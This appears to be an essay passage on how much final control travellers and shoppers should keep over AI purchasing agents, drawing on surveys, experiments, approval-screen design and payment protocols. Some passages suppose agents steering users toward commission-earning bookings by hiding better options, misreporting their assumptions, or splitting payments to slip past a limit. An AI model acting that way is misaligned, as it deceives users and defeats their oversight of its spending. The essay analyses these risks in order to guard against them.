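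The case for delegation rests more on the traveller's authority than on these results, and her authority also limits delegation. She can consent only to what she roughly understands. If she says "book anything under $1,500" and the agent puts her in a 12-bed dormitory, it has followed her words but probably gone beyond what she agreed to. She must also be able to withdraw the permission before the next booking. Within those limits, her authority lets her choose how much to approve without requiring her to approve everything.

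### She will have to answer for the result

A traveller should be able to stop her agent's plan because she will be held responsible for it. She pays for the trip, and a friend who comes along will blame her for a dawn flight. Under terms that some banks and retailers have adopted, she may also be liable for whatever her agent buys. It is unfair to hold someone responsible for a choice she had no chance to prevent.

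The argument that responsibility and control should go together supports giving the user the last word only if she is the one responsible for the plan. The agent's developer could take on that responsibility instead, for example by promising to refund any booking that the user would have rejected. Asking for her approval can even leave her worse off, if the developer shows her a 12-page itinerary with an approval button at the bottom and then holds her responsible for every mistake in it.

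A refund would cover the fare, but it wouldn't give her back three days of holiday, and nobody can apologise to her friend on her behalf. The agent can't bear the responsibility either. The worker in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example avoids the vase partly because she could lose her job or feel ashamed, and a robot rewarded only for moving boxes faces neither. When an agent gets something wrong, some person or company has to bear the loss, and part of it will usually fall on the traveller.

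A well-informed agent would make fewer mistakes, but the user would still have to answer for those it made. This gives her a strong claim to final control over the dates of a trip with friends, but a weak one over a $20 museum ticket that the developer would refund.

### The agent may be working for someone else

The arguments so far have mostly assumed that the agent is trying to help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build this into the off-switch game, where the human and the robot have no inherent conflict of interest. Commercial agents may have one:

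1. A seller or developer may profit when the agent steers the user towards certain choices.
2. The more the agent knows about her, the better it can steer her.
3. She can limit the damage if she can refuse a purchase before the agent makes it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention a garage that pays its mechanics for each repair, which gives the mechanics a reason to recommend unnecessary repairs. A developer that earns a commission on bookings has a similar reason to train its agent to book expensive hotels.

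Unlike the argument from uncertainty, this one becomes stronger as the agent learns the user's preferences. An agent that knows the traveller would pay up to $300 for a quiet room can show her a $299 room and leave out an equally quiet one for $180.

The third premise is the most doubtful, because an agent that picks the options also controls what the user can compare. Suppose hotel A is worth 60 points to her and earns the developer $5, while hotel B is worth 40 points and earns it $20. The agent shows her only hotel B. If her only alternative is to stay at home, which is worth 0 points, she will accept hotel B, and having the last word won't have helped her. Rules against hidden commissions might protect her better.

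However, a right to refuse makes other protections more effective. If the user finds a hotel worth 55 on an ordinary booking site, she can turn down hotel B, and the developer will earn a commission only if its agent offers her something at least as good, so the agent has a reason to show her hotel A. If the agent could book hotel B without asking, her search would come too late. Final control also protects her from any plan that is obviously worse than nothing.

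### What people say they want

Most people seem to want some control over what agents do, but how much depends on the task and on how researchers ask. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The researchers work at universities and don't sell agents. Each participant considered nine tasks, each from a different area of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

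People were more willing to hand over travel and communication tasks than health or professional ones. They wanted more automation if they trusted the agent more or expected to save money, and less if they worried that their lives would become less fulfilling.

Participants who wanted at least a little automation described in their own words how the AI should do the task. In 66.2% of the answers, they asked it to help or work alongside them, and in 48.0% they asked it to carry out the task itself. (An answer could count as both.) Only 8.8% explicitly kept the power to review, approve, override or make the final decision. Wheeler and colleagues say participants often wanted to keep "human involvement, oversight, or final authority", but most of the evidence for this is about involvement. The 8.8% probably underestimates how many people want the last word, since the question didn't mention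 approval. Someone who asks for help choosing a hotel may assume she will make the final choice.

Few people want to give up control when asked about it directly. Pochampally and colleagues asked 64 students, mostly in computer science, how much control they wanted when delegating to automated systems. Only 6% preferred full delegation and 5% full manual control, while 42% were comfortable sharing control and 33% wanted mostly manual control with some help. But in the main study, when the agent planned a two-day schedule, participants rated their wish for it to ask first at only 2.55 out of 5 on average. Since a student can ignore a schedule they dislike but can't unsend an email, this suggests that people mainly want to approve commitments and are happy for agents to draft plans unsupervised.

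People may also want more control than they need. Wheeler and colleagues cite a study of 844 work tasks. For nearly half of them, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary.

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, tested how much people value control over an AI partner. They had 116 people play a cooking game with the partner and earn a bonus for every dish the pair delivered. With one version of the partner, players could encourage or discourage two jobs, putting onions in the pot and delivering dishes. With a second, they could see the settings but not change them, and with a third, they couldn't see any settings. After three rounds with each version, players chose one for a final round. They did this in two of the game's five kitchens.

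In every kitchen, the partner that people could control was the most popular choice. People also rated it as more effective and enjoyable than the partner with fixed settings, even after McDonald and Gonzalez adjusted for the score. They estimated that having control improved these ratings as much as delivering one to two extra dishes did. But people cared more about whether a partner followed its settings when they had chosen those settings themselves. An agent that asks for a traveller's instructions and then ignores them may therefore annoy her more than one that never asks for them.

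In three of the kitchens, players tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the players were giving up points to make their partner more predictable. The players may also not have known which settings were best, since they had played only three rounds with the controls. Choosing how a partner cooks is also quite different from approving a holiday plan, because everyone in the game shared the goal of making more dishes.

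Wanting control doesn't settle whether someone should have it. People may overestimate their own judgement, or want to supervise agents only because today's agents make so many mistakes. A traveller might also want control over a choice that belongs partly to her friends. Conversely, someone who is happy to let an agent decide may not know that a hotel chain is paying the agent's developer.

Still, the wish to decide carries some weight. If the traveller enjoys choosing, an agent that chooses for her takes away part of the holiday, however good its choices are. And if the trip is hers, the agent should let her decide as much or as little as she wants. If she would rather hand the whole thing over, the agent shouldn't make her approve every booking just because most students in a survey would want to approve theirs.

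## When does approving a plan give the user real control?

Suppose the Lisbon traveller decides to keep the final decision for herself. Her agent sends her a finished itinerary with an "approve" button, and she presses it. She made the final decision, but the agent may have made almost every choice in the itinerary.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes the same gap in companies. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A company's directors may have the right to reject a project, but executives who know much more about it can usually get it approved.

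In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects:

1. Each tries to find out how good the projects are. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.
2. The subordinate reports whichever projects he likes.
3. If the boss is informed, she picks her favourite. If not, she accepts his suggestion, because a blind choice could turn out much worse.

Leaving aside the effort of gathering information, the boss can expect

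E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where B is the value of her favourite project and α is the share of that value she gets, on average, from the subordinate's favourite.

Suppose the traveller is the boss, B is 100, α is 0.8 and e is 0.9. If she looks into only one trip in five, E is 0.2. She can expect a good result, 77.6 points per trip, but she makes the choice on only 20% of trips. On 72% the agent chooses and she approves, and on the remaining 8% neither knows enough to book anything.

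In this model, it is rational for the boss to sign without checking because the subordinate's preferred option never harms the boss. A traveller has more reason to check, because an itinerary can be worse than staying at home.

Aghion and Tirole show that real authority moves to the subordinate when the boss has too much to oversee or too little time. They give the example of an outside examiner who first gets involved when a doctoral thesis arrives, when it is usually too late to do anything except accept it. A traveller who first sees her itinerary ten minutes before the fare expires is in a similar position.

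A rough test of a user's control is whether the plan would have been different if she had wanted something different. If the agent shows her three hotels on the same noisy street, she gets a noisy hotel whichever she picks. If she can ask for a quieter one and get it before the agent pays, her wishes affect the result.

### An experiment with approval at two stages

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested whether involving people makes an agent's work better. The agent first wrote a plan as a list of steps, then turned each step into an action, such as a payment. The 248 participants, recruited online, fell into four groups of about 60:

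- One group accepted both the plan and the actions as they were.
- One group could edit the plan, by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps.
- One group could approve each action, ask for a different one or specify it themselves.
- One group could do both.

All participants did the same six tasks in a simulation, so the tasks used no real money. They earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result. He and colleagues rated the plans from 1 to 5 and checked the results against known answers.

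| Task | Original plan | Plan after users could edit it | Correct results, no involvement | Correct results, involvement at both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 to 4.8 | 95% | 82% |
| Book return flights | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.8 | 98% | 90% |
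| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.7 | 6% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6 to 3.7 | 54% | 56% |

Editing improved the worst plan but made the three perfect ones worse. Overall, involving users didn't significantly change how often the result was correct. It helped most when the agent made a mistake that people could see and fix. In the Japan task, the plan was fine, but the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could check each action got the right result only 22% or 23% of the time, compared with 3% or 6% for those who couldn't.

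Involvement didn't help people judge when to trust the agent either. He and colleagues counted trust as well placed when someone trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups scored about 50%, which is what a person would score by trusting every original plan, since half of them were flawed. On the three flawed plans, between 3% and 27% of each group had well-placed trust.

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could change actions did so at least once. Involvement at both stages took more mental effort, and people felt less confident in the stages where they took part. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", but added that a couple had clearly needed another look.

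Even with a top-rated plan, about a third of the tasks failed, mostly because the agent filled in a detail wrongly or couldn't produce a valid action. The traveller should therefore approve both the step "book a morning flight" and the payment itself, with the flight and price filled in.

Three features of the experiment limit what it shows about holidays. The three tasks with flawed plans were also the three that people in a pilot study considered riskiest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of bad planning. The currency plan was flawed because one step contained two transactions, which the software could not handle, and few travellers would spot that. The researchers set a correct answer for every task, so nobody was checking a plan against their own tastes. People might be better at noticing a flight they would hate than a badly formatted step.

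The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old when the paper appeared. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, so reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct work that they could make worse. Later studies suggest that reviewing is still difficult. In the 2026 experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people accepted 39% of recommendations that broke a constraint, even with the constraints on the screen and no questions beforehand. In CollabSkill, which used agents from early 2026, the least skilled quarter of workers usually did worse with an agent than the agent did alone.

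### Why review is often weak

People who rely on an automated aid tend to miss what the aid misses, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. When an aid that was usually right failed to report a problem, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. An itinerary with no warning may reassure a traveller in the same way.

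The agent's plan is also a default, because it is what happens if the user changes nothing. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when they were donors unless they opted out. People can stick with a default because changing it takes effort or because they take it as advice.

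Even an active choice protects users less than it seems to. In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained why they preferred the face they had turned down. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. A traveller who chose a quiet hotel might likewise fail to notice two days later that her agent has replaced it.

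These experiments involved low stakes or unfamiliar tasks, and people may check plans more carefully when spending their own money. However, Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) questions whether human oversight of agents works well, since users often accept complex terms of service without careful review. This argument is by analogy and includes no data on agents.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people using its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, which Anthropic published a month earlier, found that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped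 checking every step and instead watched the work, stepping in when something looked wrong. That works for code because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version, but a traveler can't get an airline to restore an earlier fare.

### What does a 93% approval rate mean?

Someone with an excellent agent should approve almost everything, so an approval rate like 93% doesn't prove that people aren't paying attention.

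The simplest version of Aghion and Tirole's model makes this exact. Suppose there is a chance α that the agent's proposal is the plan she would have picked herself. She checks a share E of the proposals, always spots a wrong one when she checks, and approves everything else. Her approval rate is

1 − E × (1 − α)

Three very different users can have the same rate:

| Share of plans she checks | Share of plans that suit her | Approval rate | Unsuitable plans approved, as a share of all plans |
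|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96% | 96% | 0% |
| 20% | 80% | 96% | 16% |
| 5% | 20% | 96% | 76% |

A high approval rate could come from a careful user with a good agent or a careless user with a bad one. To tell which, a developer has to compare how often users approve good plans with how often they approve bad ones.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people accepted correct recommendations more often than wrong ones by 22 percentage points without questions and by 24 points after questions. Approval of both kinds rose after questions, but the gap hardly changed. People seem to have become more willing to say yes without becoming much worse at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, though they were not very good at this to begin with.

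Developers could run the same check on a real service by occasionally putting a harmless error into a draft, such as a museum visit on a day the museum is closed, and seeing whether users catch it before anyone pays. They should tell users beforehand that they do this.

### What an approval screen has to show

To use her final control well, the traveller needs some facts that an ordinary itinerary leaves out.

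She needs the agent's assumptions, because the itinerary may look just as coherent when one of them is wrong.

A user approving a travel plan needs to see at least one alternative that the agent rejected, and why. Otherwise she can only accept the plan or stay at home. The alternative should differ in something that matters, because a choice between two nearly identical hotels wouldn't give her any control.

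A user approving a plan needs to know which parts she can't undo, and the price doesn't show this. A $220 ticket she can't cancel deserves more of her attention than a cancellable $400 hotel booking.

If the user has seen an earlier draft, she also needs to know what has changed. Research on choice blindness suggests that she may not notice a change by herself, even if it affects something she picked.

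The confirmation screens in current payment standards are mostly about price. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases by AI agents that Google announced in September 2025. AP2's *Agent Authorization* includes the data for a sample screen, which lists the shop, item, quantity and total for the purchase of an adult Holland Lop rabbit for $150. A buyer would see exactly what she was paying, but not whether she could return the rabbit or which other rabbits the agent had considered.

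For Lisbon, a fuller screen might look like this. The last column gives what experiments have shown about each part.

| Part | What the traveller sees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | "Pay $310 now for the 10:00 flight on Friday. The whole trip comes to $1,480." | He and colleagues tested approval of single actions, which clearly helped in one task of six |
| Constraints | "Three days. Under $1,500." | Zheng and colleagues kept constraints on the screen, and people still accepted many errors |
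| Assumption | "You haven't mentioned departure times. This plan assumes you would pay $90 more to avoid leaving at 6:00." | Not tested in any of these experiments |
| Alternative | "Leave at 6:00 for $220 and take a better room for the same total." | Viappiani and colleagues found that varied suggestions helped people searching for housing, but did not test them at the moment of approval |
| Cannot be undone | "The airline will not refund this fare. You can cancel the hotel free of charge until Tuesday." | Not tested in any of these experiments |
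| Changed since yesterday | "The tile workshop is now on the second morning, because this flight lands too late for the first." | Not tested, though choice blindness gives a reason to include it |
| Buttons | "Pay for the flight", "Change something", "Reject" | He and colleagues tested editing and overriding, with mixed results |

Clicking the button buys only the flight. If the same click also bought the workshop ticket, the traveller would have to accept or refuse both together, and she might accept one she dislikes to keep the one she wants.

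The approval screen has to stay short. Some participants in He and colleagues' study complained that the plans were too detailed, and a traveller who gets a page of assumptions will probably skip it. The agent made dozens of guesses about her trip, but only a few could cause her much trouble if wrong. It can list those and put the rest, such as breakfast arrangements, behind a link.

She also has to trust the screen. An agent that misunderstands a price will show her the wrong one, as OpenAI's Operator did when it misreported the cost of its unwanted eggs. AP2 therefore requires a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code rather than a language model. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also requires the merchant to sign the basket, so the price comes from the seller. Code can reliably copy a price and a refund rule, but the agent's assumptions and the options it rejected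 have to come from the agent itself. They are harder to verify, and a dishonest or confused agent could misreport them.

### A budget is not a permission

Many users won't want to see a screen for every purchase. They can give standing permission instead, although few seem ready to. Mastercard says only one person in ten is willing to let an agent complete a purchase by itself.

The most common way to limit an agent is to set a budget, but budgets are easy to misread. A traveller who says "under $1,500" means that she would refuse a plan costing more, but she might also refuse some plans within that budget.

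With 20 flights, 30 hotels and 10 activities to choose from, the agent could put together 20 × 30 × 10 = 6,000 trips. If the traveller's budget rules out half of them, 3,000 remain. She had perhaps a handful of these in mind when she typed her budget. The others include trips with two changes of plane, hotels an hour from the centre, and a day of surfing lessons for someone who can't swim. She hasn't thought about any of those, and it would be odd to say that she agreed to them.

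One objection is that people can consent to things they haven't pictured, as when someone lets a trusted friend book whatever the friend likes. The traveller could do the same by saying, "Surprise me, anything under $1,500." But she would then be consenting by asking to be surprised, and setting a budget alone would not give that consent.

A useful standing permission therefore limits more than the agent's spending. For a flight, it might read: "Book a direct flight from my home airport on Friday, leaving between 9:00 and noon, for up to $340 including fees. Buy one ticket only. This permission ends at midnight." The traveller can picture nearly everything this allows. It prevents the agent from booking something better on its own, such as a Thursday flight for $90, but the agent can send her that option for approval.

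### How three protocols record consent

Payment companies have a practical reason to define permission precisely. If an agent buys something and the customer complains, the shop and the bank need to know what she agreed to. Three recent standards are meant to record this.

*Verifiable Intent* (2026) is a draft standard that Mastercard developed with Google. In its immediate mode, the user reviews the final purchase and signs it with a key on her device. Her signature is valid for about 15 minutes. In autonomous mode, she signs a set of limits that last between a day and a month. The agent then chooses a purchase and signs it with its own signature, which is valid for about five minutes. Mastercard's example of an autonomous request is a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from one named shop.

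Computers can check the amount, the payee and the merchant against the traveller's limits. Product names, brands, colours and sizes are included only as "informational context". If she asks for a quiet room, the record may include the word "quiet", but the automated checks won't block payment for a noisy one.

AP2 has the same two modes. When the user is present, she approves the finished basket on the trusted surface. When she will be absent, she approves conditions in advance, which AP2 calls an open mandate. Before she leaves, the agent must repeat back its interpretation of her request, and she confirms it with a fingerprint or something similar. The mandate can limit the merchants, the amount per payment, the total budget and how often the agent may buy. It can also list acceptable products, such as a shoe in red or blue.

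Product lists work well for buying shoes but poorly for planning a holiday, because the traveller can approve only things that she or the agent has already found. A list can't include the tile workshop before either of them has heard of it. The difficulty appears in one of AP2's own examples, in which a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A computer can check the price, but someone has to decide which seats count as close.

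AP2 deals sensibly with limits it can't check. If the shop's software doesn't recognise a condition, it must treat the condition as unmet, and it can then send the purchase back to the user for direct approval. A merchant who isn't sure what the user wants can also require her confirmation. According to Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, merchants can also judge whether they need further confirmation under Verifiable Intent. Merchants have mixed motives in making this decision, because they want to avoid disputes but also want the sale.

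The Legal Context Protocol instead records the seller's terms, such as which country's law applies and how the parties will settle a dispute. It has four levels. At the first, the seller publishes its terms at a standard web address where the agent can read them, and going ahead with the purchase counts as consent (Legal Context Protocol, *Level 1*). The second adds a digital fingerprint that proves which version of the terms applied. At the third, the agent compares the terms with its user's declared policy, then signs them itself or, if the policy says so, passes them to a human to sign. The fourth connects the purchase to services such as dispute resolution.

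| | Verifiable Intent | Agent Payments Protocol | Legal Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the record is for | Showing that the agent kept within the user's limits | Showing what the user or agent authorised | Showing which terms applied |
| If the user is present | She signs the final purchase | She approves the final basket and payment | She may sign the terms |
| If she is absent | She has signed limits, and the agent signs the purchase | She has approved conditions, and the agent signs the purchase | The agent proceeds or signs under her policy |
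| What software can check | Amount, payee, merchant | Merchants, listed products, amounts, budget, frequency | Whether the terms have changed |
| What can bring her back in | A merchant's request for confirmation | An unclear condition or a merchant's request | Her own policy |

In a dispute, these records would let a bank distinguish a customer who approved a $310 flight from one whose agent ignored a $250 limit. Bank terms that treat everything an agent does as authorised don't distinguish between the two.

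But a signature is limited evidence of control. If the traveller signs a budget and the agent books a miserable trip within it, the record will show that the agent behaved correctly, even though Fourez promises consumers that "delegation does not mean loss of control". AP2's standard fields don't record the agent's assumptions or the options it rejected, so a court relying on those fields could see what the traveller signed without learning what the agent kept from her. Developers may add fields of their own.

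The Legal Context Protocol's developers acknowledge this sort of limit. In *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the American Arbitration Association, which helps run the standard, says that the protocol isn't a checkpoint and won't slow or block a deal. It also doesn't make an agreement enforceable. The protocol's guidance warns sellers not to assume that an agent's signature proves the agent had authority to sign. The traveller's agent could therefore accept a strict cancellation policy that she never read, and the record would prove only that the policy was there.

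### When should the agent stop and ask?

The traveller needs a rule for deciding which purchases deserve an approval screen. It should take account of how much she could lose, whether she can undo the purchase, and how likely the agent is to be wrong. One way to combine these is

risk = p × [d × u + (1 − d) × S]

where p is the chance that she would reject the purchase if she understood it, d is the chance that she notices in time to undo it, u is the cost of undoing it, and S is what she loses if she is stuck with it.

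If reviewing a screen properly costs her about $5 in time and effort, the agent can follow these rules:

- If no permission covers the purchase, the agent prepares it and waits, however small the risk.
- If a permission covers it and the risk is below $5, the agent buys and tells her at once, giving the deadline for cancelling if there is one.
- If the risk is above $5, the agent shows her the approval screen.
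- If the risk is high because the agent is unsure of one preference, it asks about that preference before it prepares the screen.

A refundable hotel shows why telling her matters. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that she would reject it, cancelling takes $5 worth of trouble, and a bad hotel would spoil $100 worth of her trip. If the agent sends a clear message and she has a 0.95 chance of reading it in time, the risk is

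0.3 × (0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 100) ≈ $2.93

The agent can book under a standing permission. But if the confirmation goes to an inbox that the user rarely opens, and her chance of noticing that she needs a refund falls to 0.5, the risk rises to $15.75 and the agent should ask first.

The $220 flight is non-refundable, so she can't undo anything and d is 0. If there is a 0.3 chance that she would reject it, the risk is $66, and the agent should ask about departure times and then show her the screen. If the chance is 0.05, the risk is still $11.

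But if the agent puts the chance at 0.02, the risk is $4.40 and the rule lets it buy under a broad permission. In case the agent is overconfident, the traveller can add a fixed limit that no estimate overrides, such as requiring her approval for any non-refundable payment above $50 unless she has already named the flight and a maximum fare. Software outside the agent should enforce this limit and also apply it to the running total, so that the agent can't avoid it by making five payments of $45.

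The weekly grocery order suits standing permission best. If there is a 0.2 chance of a wrong item and the mistake costs her $4, the expected loss is 80 cents per order, and asking her every week would waste her time. AP2's limits fit this case well because she can name the shop, list the products, cap each payment and allow one order a week. These mistakes could still cost her about $42 over a year, so she should check the permission every month or two, even if she never reviews an order.

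For some groceries, price is a poor guide to how much a wrong choice matters. Suppose the shop has run out of a user's usual cereal, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the substitute contains nuts, to which her son is severely allergic. If she considers a reaction as bad as losing $50,000, the expected loss is $50 on a $4 box. The agent should leave the cereal out or ask her, and buy the rest as usual.
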